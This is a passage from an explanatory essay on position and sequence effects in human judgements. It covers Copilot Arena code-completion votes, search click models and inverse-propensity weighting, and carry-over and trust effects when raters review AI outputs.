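| Preference for A with no order effect | A's wins from the bottom if 72% skip it | A's wins from the bottom if the top has a head start | A's average if 72% skip | A's average with a head start |
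|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 52.8% | 54.9% |
| 75% | 21.0% | 32.8% | 57.0% | 63.8% |
| 90% | 25.2% | 59.4% | 61.2% | 78.8% |

Researchers therefore can't learn much from completions of similar quality about whether developers skip the bottom one or read both and favor the top one. They could learn more by occasionally pairing a good completion with one that contains an obvious error and putting the faulty one on top. If most developers still accepted the faulty completion, they must be skipping the other, but if most chose the bottom one, the better explanation would be that they read both and favor the top one.

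In Arena's early post, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 86.7% of its votes when its completion was on top and 23.4% when it was at the bottom. Gemini Flash won 85% and 12.8%. If a fixed share of voters skipped the bottom completion, the gap between the two positions would equal that share for every model, but it was 63.3 points for Sonnet and 72.2 for Flash. If the top position instead gave every model the same advantage, the gaps in log-odds would be roughly equal. They were 3.06 for Sonnet and 3.65 for Flash.

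So neither account quite fits, and neither does the simplest form of satisficing, under which the better model should gain at least as much from being on top as the weaker one does. Sonnet's figure was 10.6 points higher than Flash's at the bottom but only 1.7 points higher on top. Perhaps something about Sonnet's completions, such as their length, drew the attention of people who would otherwise have ignored the bottom slot. I wouldn't put much weight on this pattern, though, because Arena offered the two models as an example and may have picked a striking one. The two models may also have faced different opponents.

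More flexible statistical models could handle such differences. Butler and Whelan describe one that treats a team at home and the same team away as two separate competitors. Applied to code completions, it would give each language model one strength for the top slot and another for the bottom, which nearly doubles the number of quantities to estimate.

Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, lets the order effect depend on the average strength of the two competitors. He had chess in mind, where strong players may be better at exploiting the first move, although his evidence for this from 11,802 decisive games was inconclusive. The same approach could test whether developers satisfice by choosing the first acceptable completion they read. If they do, the top completion should have a larger advantage when both are good than when both are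 mediocre, because it is more likely to be acceptable.

### A leaderboard without an order term

Chi and colleagues did not include an order term in their ranking. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to predict whether the top completion would win each vote. They coded each vote as +1 for the model on top and −1 for the model at the bottom. They specify in an appendix that the regression has no intercept, which is a constant added to every prediction.

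With this coding, an intercept would have represented the effect of order. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes this as the typical approach. Without an intercept, the regression predicts that two equally strong models each win half the time, whichever is on top, but the top completion won 86% of the votes.

Because the order is random, this doesn't favour any particular model, but it makes the models look more alike than they are. If the head-start account is right, A's real advantage of 0.405 in log-odds would appear as about 0.2. The estimates also don't correct for chance differences in how often each model is shown on top. A model with 2,000 votes will typically be on top about one percentage point more or less often than half the time, which moves its win rate by about 0.8 points in the dilution example.

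Adding an order term is unlikely to change the broad ranking, in which DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on top and GPT-4o mini last. It matters more in the middle, where five models had similar scores, because it should make the estimates more precise and might separate some of those models.

Chi and colleagues tested whether completion length and model speed affected the ranking by adding both to the regression. Longer completions tended to win more often, while the effect of speed was less certain. A few models in the middle swapped places, but the broad tiers stayed the same. Neither the original ranking nor the adjusted one accounts for position, which is probably a much stronger influence than length or speed. Copilot Arena records which model was on top in every vote, so anyone with the full records could add position to the regression without collecting new data.

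### Showing the same pair in both orders

Researchers can counterbalance the order, rather than leave it to chance, by showing each order to the same number of people. According to a textbook chapter from Crump Lab, this also lets them see order effects by analysing the results for each order separately. But if each pair has only one vote, they still need a swap test to find out which individual verdicts depend on order.

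The same developer can compare the same two completions twice, with their positions swapped the second time. This keeps the developer's taste constant, but they may remember their first choice and repeat it, which would hide a position effect. The first judgement can also affect the second in other ways. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that when each person goes through two conditions in turn, combining the two sequences gives the correct average effect only if the average carry-over from the first condition to the second is the same in both sequences. If developers who first see A on top remember their choice better than those who first see B on top, a simple average of the two groups could be wrong even if the groups are the same size.

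It would also be hard to do this inside a code editor. Once a developer accepts a completion, the code is in the file and the choice has been made. Researchers could recreate the choice later as a separate task, but people asked to compare two completions will probably read both, and the habit under study may disappear.

Showing each order to a different developer avoids the memory problem, but the two may disagree because they have different tastes. Comparing them with pairs who saw the same order helps show how much of the disagreement comes from the order. In the dilution example, two developers who see A and B in opposite orders choose the same completion only 24% of the time, while two who see the same order agree 76% of the time. Taken alone, the 76% figure could overstate how much developers agree about good code, because it mostly reflects a shared habit of choosing the top completion.

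Both methods need two votes per pair. Some researchers then keep only the pairs in which the same completion wins in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* calls the share of such pairs winner coverage. If the two votes were independent, winner coverage in the dilution example would be 24%, and A would win 61.6% of the remaining pairs, close to the true 60%. Separating A from B would take about 560 votes in total, only slightly fewer than the 590 needed when an analyst averages the two slots.

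For ranking models, showing each pair twice, once in each order, saves almost nothing and covers only half as many coding tasks. Randomizing the order and including an order term in the analysis seems better. Showing both orders is more useful when the individual labels matter, such as when a company plans to train a reward model on them. A team that mainly wants a ranking can still repeat a small sample with the order swapped, as *PARIKSHA* did with 10% of its comparisons, to find out how many verdicts depend on order.

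### Keeping only votes for the bottom completion

A more drastic remedy is to discard every vote for the top completion. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) did this when testing how well 13 AI judges predicted developers' choices. It used about 500 examples each of code completions, chat answers and code edits. The completions came from Copilot Arena, and the researchers kept only cases where the developer had accepted the second completion, because developers who accepted the first might never have looked at the second.

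If 72% of voters really do skip the bottom completion, this filter works well. In the earlier example, A wins 16.8% of votes when it is at the bottom and B wins 11.2%, a ratio of exactly 60 to 40. The filter discards 86% of the votes, but most of those are uninformative. With the filter, an analyst would need to collect about 660 votes to separate A from B, compared with 1,200 if they kept every vote and ignored position.

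Under the head-start account, however, the filter exaggerates A's advantage. A wins 19.6% from the bottom and B wins 9.8%, so A gets 67% of the surviving votes. The bottom completion must be clearly better to overcome the top one's head start, and A produces clearly better completions more often than B.

The filter also changes which pairs remain in the sample. A developer who presses Shift+Tab has usually found something wrong with the top completion or something unusually good about the bottom one. The filter removes most pairs in which both completions were fine, because developers accept the top one in those cases. Developers who like to compare suggestions will also be overrepresented. The remaining votes are more deliberate but less representative of developers' choices overall.

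This filter could affect what Mittal and colleagues conclude about AI judges. They found that, for completions, the judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code worked as intended, and less to whether it was explicit and clear. If developers mostly choose the bottom completion when the top one looks confusing, the filter would make them seem more concerned with clarity than they are. But the judges also tended to give clarity too little weight in code edits, where the researchers kept votes for either option, so the filter is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

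Mittal and colleagues checked the votes by asking human annotators to judge 30 of the completion pairs. The majority agreed with the original developer on 25 of them (83.3%). Agreement was lower for chat answers (70%) and code edits (66.7%). This is good evidence that the votes left after filtering reflect real differences in the code. It doesn't show that they are representative, because a filter that tended to keep pairs with one clearly better completion would also raise agreement.

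A further problem is that the correct answer is now always "second", so an AI judge that always picked the second completion would score 100%. Mittal and colleagues therefore ran each judge in both orders and also reported its accuracy on the verdicts that stayed the same when the order changed. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on this measure, with 68.1%, compared with an overall accuracy of 55.6%. This measure is safer, but each judge is scored only on the pairs where it was consistent, and those pairs differ between judges.

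Because the label is constant, a regression with an intercept could fit these votes perfectly by always predicting "second", without learning anything about code. To prevent this, the analyst has to leave out the intercept or randomly reassign the two slots first. Leaving out the intercept was a mistake in the leaderboard, however, which uses votes for both slots.

Copilot Arena records how long each vote took, so researchers could use a less strict filter that also keeps votes for the top completion if they took, say, 9 seconds or more, the median time for bottom votes. Some of those developers will have been reading slowly or looking away from the screen, but the sample would again include cases where someone compared the two completions and preferred the top one. Dropping users who never choose the bottom completion is less promising, because the average user cast only seven votes, and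 someone who picks the top completion 86% of the time has a 35% chance of doing so seven times in a row.

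## Search results shown in a switched order

Copilot Arena's records can't show whether a developer read the bottom completion before accepting the top one, but an eye-tracker could. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) at Cornell University used one to study people searching with Google. They gave students ten questions to answer. For five, the students had to find a particular web page, such as the homepage of a statistician named Michael Jordan. For the other five, they had to find a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain.

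In the first phase, 34 undergraduates saw Google's normal results, and the eye-tracker worked properly for 29 of them. They looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more often. They mostly read from top to bottom. When they clicked the first result, they had already looked at the second result 57% of the time and the third result 30% of the time.

The students may have trusted Google's order, or the first result may have been better. To find out, the researchers tested another 22 students and secretly changed the order for some of them. A program between the browser and Google gave each student the results in their normal order, with the top two swapped, or with the whole page reversed. The eye-tracker produced usable data for 16 students, six of whom saw the normal order and five each of the other two. When asked afterwards, none of the students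 said they had suspected anything.

Separate judges compared how promising the results looked from the title and short extract that Google displays. The table combines the normal and swapped conditions and counts the searches in which a student clicked just one of the top two results.

| Judges' opinion | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second | First result's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First looked more relevant | 34 | 2 | 94% |
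| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 | 83% |
| Second looked more relevant | 15 | 9 | 63% |

Most of these clicks went to the first result even when the judges thought the second was better, though relevance clearly mattered too. An order term δ of about 1.7 and an advantage of about 1.2 for the more relevant result fit all three rows, so position affected clicks more than relevance did.

These results come from only 84 clicks by a small group of students, and the judges disagreed with each other on 17.5% of the comparisons where both had a preference. Some students may have clicked a result that the judges ranked lower because they thought it was better. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), a longer account of the experiment, counts a result as viewed if the student's eyes rested on it once, so students may have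 read the first result and only glanced at the second. The 2005 paper concludes that the students trusted Google, but the 2007 paper calls this a conjecture.

When a page of ten results was shown in reverse order, students looked further down, and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.66 to 4.03. The average would have stayed at 2.66 if they had chosen by position alone, and would have moved to about 8.3 if they had kept choosing the same results. The actual move was about a quarter of that full shift, and the results they clicked were less relevant on average.

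*In Google We Trust* (2007), by Bing Pan and colleagues, also had 22 Cornell students, the same three conditions and several of the same researchers, so it is probably another analysis of the same experiment and not independent confirmation. Students spent 10.9 seconds looking over a reversed page, 6.5 seconds on a normal one and 5.8 seconds on one with the top two results swapped, according to the Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U study reveals students trust in Google* (2007). The poor results at the top of the reversed page apparently made students more careful, but swapping only the top two did not.

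### A replication in Germany

In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in April 2016 with 25 students in Germany. The students used prepared results pages and could not type their own queries. After each task, they rated the relevance of every result themselves.

Google's top result drew about 80% of first clicks in its normal place, about 55% in second place and about 50% at the bottom of the reversed page. It got more first clicks than any other result in all three positions. In a statistical model of the data, position influenced where students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked.

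Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that people had become better at searching, or that their students, who mostly studied library science and related subjects, were unusually good at it. The ratings could also explain part of the difference from the Cornell results. Students rated the search results after the task, so they may have rated a result higher because they had found the answer on its page. This would make clicks seem to follow relevance more closely than they did.

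How much people rely on rank also depends on what they are looking for. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (2007), people looking for a fact tried the top results even when these seemed less relevant, while those looking for a particular website could recognise it more easily in the list.

Oddly, the best result in the German data lost almost as many clicks when it was moved to second place as when it was moved to tenth. This may be chance, since each condition had only about eight students. But it would also make sense if a result's clicks depend on what appears above it. In second place, the best result was below another strong result, while in tenth place, on the reversed page, the nine results above it were mostly weaker.

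### Two models of a click

Search companies want to learn from clicks, so they need a model of how position affects them. In the position-based model, a click requires someone to examine the result and judge it relevant:

P(click) = P(examined at that rank) × P(judged relevant).

In position-based click models, the chance that a user examines a result depends only on its rank, and the chance that they judge it favourably depends only on the result itself. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, point out that this ignores the other results on the page. Someone who finds the answer in the first result may never look at an equally good second one.

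The cascade model takes this into account. The reader starts at the top, considers each result in turn, and stops at the first one that seems relevant. If rᵢ is the chance that result i seems relevant, then

P(click on result 3) = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)r₃.

Suppose the third result has a 60% chance of seeming relevant. It gets clicked 49% of the time if the two results above it each have a 10% chance of seeming relevant, but only 5% of the time if they each have a 70% chance. The position-based model would predict the same click rate in both cases.

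*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell and Taylor, 2008) tested several explanations of position bias in clicks by altering the rankings of a major search engine. Clicks on the first few results were best explained by the cascade model, in which users read down the list and stop at the first result worth clicking. The data did not support the explanations that attention simply declines down the page or that some users always click the top result.

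The cascade model is not literally true, though. It allows exactly one click per search, but people often click several results or none. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) examined searches on Thumbtack, a website for hiring professionals such as plumbers and cleaners. When customers contacted exactly two professionals from a list, they contacted the lower one first about 30% of the time.

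Chapelle and Zhang's model allows for readers who continue after a disappointing click or give up without clicking. It also separates how relevant a result looks from how satisfying the page turns out to be. It predicted click rates for results in first place more accurately than the older models.

### Correcting clicks for attention

Joachims and colleagues first tried a remedy that needs no model of attention. If a student skipped the second result and clicked the third, the researchers recorded a preference for the third over the second. In the first phase, these preferences matched the judges' about 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Agreement with the judges stayed near 80% when the researchers swapped the top two results or reversed the order of the page.

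But a preference of this kind always contradicts the displayed order, much like a vote for the bottom completion in Copilot Arena. A search engine that learns only from such preferences tends to reverse its own ranking.

Inverse-propensity weighting uses all the clicks instead. The propensity is the chance that someone examines a result at a given rank, and dividing the click rate by it gives an estimate of relevance. Suppose one result gets 30 clicks per 100 showings at a rank that everyone examines. Its estimated relevance is 0.3/1 = 0.3. Another gets 12 clicks per 100 showings at a rank that only 20% of people examine. Its estimated relevance is 0.12/0.2 = 0.6, twice that of the first result, even though it got fewer than half as many clicks.

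The same calculation can be done by counting each click at the lower rank as five, so 12 clicks become 60. This weighting also multiplies the effect of chance. When each result is shown 100 times, the margin of error is about 9 points for the first result and 32 points for the second.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used these weights to train search rankings on simulated clicks. With enough data, the trained ranking came close to one trained on complete human ratings. A ranking trained on unweighted clicks hardly improved with more data, because the extra clicks repeated the same bias. With little data, the unweighted version did better unless the researchers limited the largest weights.

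Underestimating the examination rate causes a larger error than overestimating it. If the true rate is 20% but the analyst assumes 40%, the second result's estimated relevance is 0.3, which is too low but still closer to the true value of 0.6 than the raw click rate of 0.12. If the analyst assumes 10%, the estimate is 1.2, which is impossible for a probability.

### Small random swaps

Ordinary click records don't show how often people examine each position, because the top results are usually better as well as more visible. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2018) explains how swapping results solves this. The search engine moves its usual top result to, say, fifth place in randomly chosen searches. Because the choice is random, the results that move are, on average, as relevant as those that stay. If the usual top result gets 30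 clicks per 100 showings in first place and 6 in fifth, people examine fifth place 20% as often as first.

In their 2016 work, Joachims and colleagues spent a week swapping the top result on a search engine for scientific articles with one from a random rank down to 21. They estimated that users examined the least-viewed rank about 12% as often as first place. They then trained a new ranking on about 7,200 weighted clicks, collected over 21 days, and it beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking in a live comparison.

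Moving the best result far down the page can annoy users, so Thumbtack mostly swapped neighbouring results. Half of its visitors were in the experiment, and each of their searches normally had a single swap, chosen from 11 possible pairs. The ratios for neighbouring ranks can be multiplied to compare ranks that are further apart. For example, if people examine second place 60% as often as first, and third place 70% as often as second, they examine third place 42% as often as first.

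The swaps reduced the share of visitors who contacted a professional by about 0.5%, a drop small enough to be chance. Position had a large effect in the first few places, but much less than Thumbtack had estimated from its ordinary records. That estimate had included some of the effect of the top professionals' quality. A new ranking that used the corrected rates, along with a few other changes, increased the share of visitors who contacted someone by 1.6%.

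Shuffling the whole list would have been simpler to analyse, but Demsyn-Jones argues that visitors might notice the random order and stop trusting the list, which would change the behaviour under study. The Cornell students looked longer at the reversed page, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

Some companies may not need new swaps. Agarwal and colleagues used records from periods when a search engine had several versions of its ranking, which often put the same result in different places. If users get a version at random, the differences between versions work like swaps. The method gave good estimates for Google Drive's search and for a search engine for scientific papers.

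### When people trust the top rank

All of this assumes that rank affects only whether people examine a result. But people may also judge the same result more favourably because it is at the top. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) contrasts this explanation with the idea that people want to save mental effort. Glick et al. attribute the effect of rank partly to scarce attention but mainly to the search engine's reputation, which people use as a substitute for the reputation of each website.

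Attention may not fully explain the effect of position on Thumbtack either. Even when visitors had scrolled past at least ten professionals, contacts fell more steeply down the list than the company's estimate of quality did. However, visitors may not have read every listing they scrolled past, and the company's estimate may have missed qualities that customers noticed.

*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) proved that weighting clicks cannot generally correct for this kind of trust. An invented example shows why. Suppose everyone examines the result in first place and 20% of people examine the one in fifth. People who examine a relevant result click it 90% of the time in either place, but they click an irrelevant one 40% of the time in first place and only 10% of the time in fifth.

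In first place, a result with a 20% chance of being relevant has a click rate of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%. In fifth place, a result with a 50% chance of being relevant has a click rate of 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 10%. Dividing by the examination rates, 1 and 0.2, gives 0.5 for both, so the two results look equally good after the correction even though the second is 2.5 times as likely to be relevant.

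Changing how much a click counts in each position doesn't help, because no single weight works for both relevant and irrelevant results. A click in fifth place has to count 5 times as much as one in first to treat relevant results equally in both places, but 20 times as much to treat irrelevant results equally.

Vardasbi and colleagues instead subtract the clicks that an irrelevant result would get at that rank, then rescale the rest, which makes both estimates correct. In first place, users click an irrelevant result 40% of the time and a relevant one 90%, so the estimate is (50 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 0.2. In fifth place, the rates are 2% and 18%, so the estimate is (10 − 2)/(18 − 2) = 0.5.

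Those rates are hard to find because swaps alone measure the effects of attention and trust together, and the drop in clicks depends on the result's relevance. In this example, moving a relevant result from first to fifth place cuts its clicks to a fifth, while moving an irrelevant one cuts them to a twentieth. Thumbtack knew that trust might distort its results but chose the simpler weighting. It later tested a model that allowed for trust, but that model did not replace the simpler one.

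### Ranked results and voting preferences

The order of search results can also change people's opinions. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters from the United States and India. Rankings biased towards one candidate shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. The researchers could disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it.

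These percentages are easy to misread as shares of all voters. If 50 of 100 voters support a candidate, a 20% increase in supporters makes 60, but winning over 20% of all the voters would make 70. The difference is greater when the candidate starts with fewer supporters. If only 20 voters support the candidate, an 80% increase adds 16. Zweig's *Watching the watchers* discusses how such figures spread through the press, including Epstein's statement that rankings could shift as many as 80% of voters in some groups.

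*A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2016) tested the effect again and presented methods for suppressing it. Because it comes from the same two researchers, it is weaker support than an independent replication would be.

The ranking may have changed people's opinions by affecting which pages they read, rather than how they judged each page. Someone who reads five articles praising a candidate and none criticising them may reasonably form a better opinion of that candidate. Asking people to read every page, in different orders, would show how much of the effect remains when everyone has the same information.

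### Lists ranked by an AI system

AI tools also produce ranked lists, such as recommended products or several candidate answers. Developers could use small swaps in these lists to measure how much position affects what people choose, which matters most when the tool learns from those choices. Demsyn-Jones warns that a ranking based on past contact rates can perpetuate itself, because the top professionals get more contacts, which keep them at the top. An AI system that learns from accepted answers could entrench its early rankings in the same way.

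A search result shows only a title and an extract, but users can usually read a candidate answer in full before choosing it, which helps them judge it. An answer can still look better than it is if users would have to check its facts elsewhere.

The problem is harder when an AI search tool writes a single answer. If the answer mentions only five of 50 relevant pages, users have no chance of examining the other 45. Vardasbi and colleagues note that inverse-propensity weighting requires every item to have some chance of being examined. Weighting can't reveal the quality of a hidden page from its lack of clicks, so the developer would have to show some of those pages occasionally.

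### A reviewer told to read everything

Most search users stop once they have what they need, but a paid reviewer may have to judge every item, so the examination rates from web search don't apply to reviewers. The judges at Cornell are a closer comparison because, in the first phase, they saw all the results from a page in random order and had to enter a number beside each one before they could submit the form.

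A reviewer can complete a form without reading every item with equal care. A supervisor could check for this by placing items with known problems at random positions. If reviewers catch 80% of them near the start and 40% near the end, their sensitivity has halved.

Trust in the ranking is more likely to carry over, because it can affect people who read everything. A reviewer who knows that an AI system put an answer first may judge it more leniently. But the search experiments probably overstate this risk, because users who click the first result are often just choosing where to start and can go back to try the second. A reviewer's rating is a final judgement, so it may depend less on rank. If the list puts the most suspicious items first, trust in the ranking could instead make reviewers judge those items more harshly.

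Small random swaps would work in a review queue, and they would do little harm if the reviewer reads the whole queue anyway. Weighting is less useful there because it corrects averages, not individual decisions. Suppose reviewers examine only 20% of the last 100 outputs in a queue and flag 12, catching every problem in the outputs they examine. Weighting gives an estimate of 60 problems, which is useful for measuring how often the AI system fails, but it doesn't identify which outputs contain the other 48.

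## Raters working through a sequence of outputs

Even raters who read every output read them one after another, so each judgement can depend on what came before. The previous output may raise or lower the next rating, and a rater's standard may shift during an hour of work. When all the outputs come from one AI system, the first few may also affect how closely the rater checks the rest.

### Carry-over from the previous item

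Companies that hire online workers to label data usually give each batch of items to several people in the same order. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a worker's rating of one item depended on that worker's rating of the item before. Their model for worker i and item t is

rating(i, t) = β₀ + β₁ × rating(i, t−1) + β₂ × expert rating(t) + noise.

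If workers judge each item on its own, β₁ is zero. It is positive if ratings move towards the previous one (assimilation) and negative if they move away from it. A negative β₁ could come from contrast or from the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely to come next. A worker who has just answered "true" three times may expect the next answer to be "false".

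A generous worker gives high scores to neighbouring items even when one score doesn't influence the next. To allow for this, Mathur and colleagues added each worker's overall share of "true" answers to their statistical model for yes-or-no tasks. For scores on a scale, they measured each score against the worker's own average.

The effect was negative in the two yes-or-no tasks, where workers judged whether one sentence followed from another or which of two events happened first. Among workers who were at least 60% accurate, β₁ was −0.17 in the sentence task and −0.57 in the event task. On an item that would otherwise be a toss-up, these workers would repeat their previous label about 48% of the time in the sentence task and 43% in the event task.

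Scores for machine translations moved the other way. Workers rated 100 translations per batch on a 100-point scale, and β₁ was 0.03 for reliable workers and 0.19 for those who failed the quality checks. Among reliable workers, β₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were still learning to use the scale at the start.

The effect of 0.03 is probably an underestimate. Mathur and colleagues had no expert ratings of the translations, so they measured each one's quality by the average rating from at least 15 workers. Those workers had all seen the translations in the same order, so the average already included some of the carry-over, which the model counted as quality. In a simpler comparison, translations that came after a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that came after a bad one. That figure may be too high,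 since the translations that followed good ones may have happened to be better.

Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the gap from 0.18 to 0.12, because they all saw the outputs in the same order. Mathur and colleagues point out that someone could lower a translation system's score by always showing its output after a bad one. If the order of the systems is random, each system's average should be about right, but the scores of individual translations remain biased, which matters when developers use them to train an automatic evaluator.

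It isn't clear why the two kinds of task gave opposite results. The gambler's fallacy makes more sense with two labels than with a 100-point scale, but the tasks also differed in subject and difficulty.

### A standard that shifts

A rater's first few items can also set the standard for a whole session. Scholer and colleagues (2013) asked people to judge the relevance of documents to a search topic. Each person started with highly relevant, moderately relevant or irrelevant documents, and then everyone judged the same mixed set. Those who started with irrelevant documents gave the shared set higher scores. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) reports the same tendency in language models that judged documents in batches.

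This is a contrast effect, unlike the assimilation in the translation scores. The two results are compatible, because people may learn what to expect from a long run of poor documents, while a single poor translation only affects where they start on the scale for the next one. If raters see a weak chatbot's answers for the first half hour, they may be too generous to the answers that follow.

Raters' standards may also drift without any change in the material. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck, Eckman and colleagues analysed labels from 908 Americans who each marked hate speech and offensive language in 50 tweets. They had sorted 3,000 tweets into batches at random, so the last tweets in a batch should have been about as hateful as the first. But the fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech and 4.5 points less likely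 to be labelled offensive.

The evidence for this drop is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. About 15 people labelled each batch in the same order, so only 60 different tweets appeared in each position, yet the analysis treats all 44,550 labels as independent. If the share of people who call a tweet hateful has a standard deviation of 30 points across tweets, chance differences between the tweets would typically produce a slope of about 0.038 points per position. The measured slope was 0.057. Beck and colleagues note that failed randomisation could explain the trend.

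If the drop is real, they think tiredness or boredom is the most likely cause. The labels can't show whether people were reading less carefully or had started to require more evidence. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by adding tweets with known correct labels and measuring sensitivity and specificity.

The order of the questions may matter more than the order of the tweets. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, but 39.3% when asked about offensive language first.

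Some recent studies of AI evaluation shuffle the items without measuring the effect of order. For *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people rated AI responses in a new random order each session. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), each participant rated 50 sentences in random order, along with two attention checks. *Who and What?* (2026), which studies why people label offensive language differently, lists item order among the influences it does not analyze.

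### First impressions of an AI system

Raters who see many outputs from one system also form a view of the system. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) studied this in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*. They showed 111 participants 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. About half of the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. Everyone rated their trust in the system after every five pictures.

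Order had no detectable effect on the trust of novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy either way, probably because they couldn't spot many of the errors. It did affect the trust of participants who had studied entomology for at least a year. Those who saw the errors first reported less trust, on average, than any other group.

However, much of that gap could arise without any bias. Suppose a participant's trust always equals the share of labels that have been right so far. Trust would then average about 80% across the eight ratings for someone who saw the correct labels first and 17% for someone who saw the errors first, even though both would end at 47.5%.

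The results from the end of the sequence are better evidence because everyone had by then seen the same 40 labels. Trained participants still estimated the system's accuracy differently depending on the order. Among those who saw the correct labels first, 21 of 28 said their trust had fallen. Among those who saw the errors first, only 8 of 27 said it had risen, and 11 said they did not trust the system at all. One participant noticed that the system had improved but still distrusted it because its early mistakes were "too scandalous".

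In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) also measured mistakes. They gave 110 students a tool that searched cooking videos for actions and ingredients, and asked them to check whether kitchen staff had followed a list of rules. Four rules involved things the tool detected well, such as carrots, and four involved things it detected badly, such as pineapples.

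Students who started with the tool's strengths got more of the rules wrong. Order explained about 6% of the variation in their errors. Students who started with its weaknesses made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well it detected what it was good at. Explanations of the tool's answers did not measurably reduce errors, but they made students more confident about predicting what the tool would detect. Those predictions were right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

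Nourani and colleagues think students relied too much on the tool because they saw it do well at the start. But these students also reached the hard rules last, when they may have been tired or in a hurry. Practice should have helped them with those rules, so it can't explain the result. Giving both groups the same new rules at the end would be a cleaner test.

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, found much smaller effects in two larger experiments. People saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where an AI model had found a face, and they had six seconds to confirm or move the box. In the first experiment, with 359 people, the boxes were right 60% of the time overall. Halfway through, their accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for some people and fell from 80% to 40% for others, while for the rest it stayed at 60%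 throughout.

People placed the boxes about equally well in all three groups, and their trust ratings at the end were nearly identical. The clearest order effect appeared on difficult photographs where the model's box was wrong. There, the participant's final box covered 19% of the model's box if the model had started badly, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Even someone who corrected every box perfectly would leave a 12.5% overlap, because half of the wrong boxes partly covered the face. Overlap exceeded that baseline by 6.5 points after a bad start and 11.5 points otherwise.

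In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed the model had been updated in between. Its accuracy in the first session had no detectable effect on how often they agreed with it in the second.

The task may explain why these effects were smaller than those in the insect study. Participants could often see for themselves whether a box was in the right place, so they had less need to rely on the model's track record. The change in accuracy was also smaller than a switch from always right to always wrong.

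### Trust in a chatbot's advice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with a language model. It shows how quickly a few outputs can change people's trust, and what people need to know for that to happen. It doesn't replicate the earlier studies, because it changes how often the assistant is right as well as when.

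In the third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability, then got advice on five of them. Some talked to a chatbot for up to five minutes per question, while others saw only a one-line hint. On the first four questions, the advice was always right for some students and always wrong for others. Half the students learned the correct answer after each question. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advice on it was always wrong. The table shows how often students who talked to the chatbot gave up their correct answer.

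| | Chatbot right on the first four | Chatbot wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Students adjusted their trust only when they could check the advice. When they didn't have the correct answers, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. This fits the insect study, where order affected only the people who could recognise errors.

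Feedback did not always help students catch errors. When the chatbot had been right four times, students who knew this from feedback were more likely to accept its wrong answer than students who didn't. Trusting a source with a good record is reasonable, but it makes rare errors harder to catch, and finding those errors is often the job of people who review AI outputs.

Trust in the chatbot started high, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to gain trust as it proved reliable. In their second experiment, students received no feedback and were unsure about the fifth question. They accepted the chatbot's answer to it about 90% of the time, whether the chatbot had been right on all, half or none of the previous questions.

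The design doesn't show whether early errors matter more than late ones. In the first experiment, the chatbot was right on two of the first four questions for 44 students, and the order was random. Comparing those who saw both correct answers first with those who saw both errors first would test this directly, but only about seven students would fall into each group.

### When a schedule looks like an order effect

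Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found evidence of the gambler's fallacy in sequences of decisions by asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. The asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they had approved the previous one. Scheduling is unlikely to explain this, because hearing similar cases together would tend to make neighbouring decisions match.

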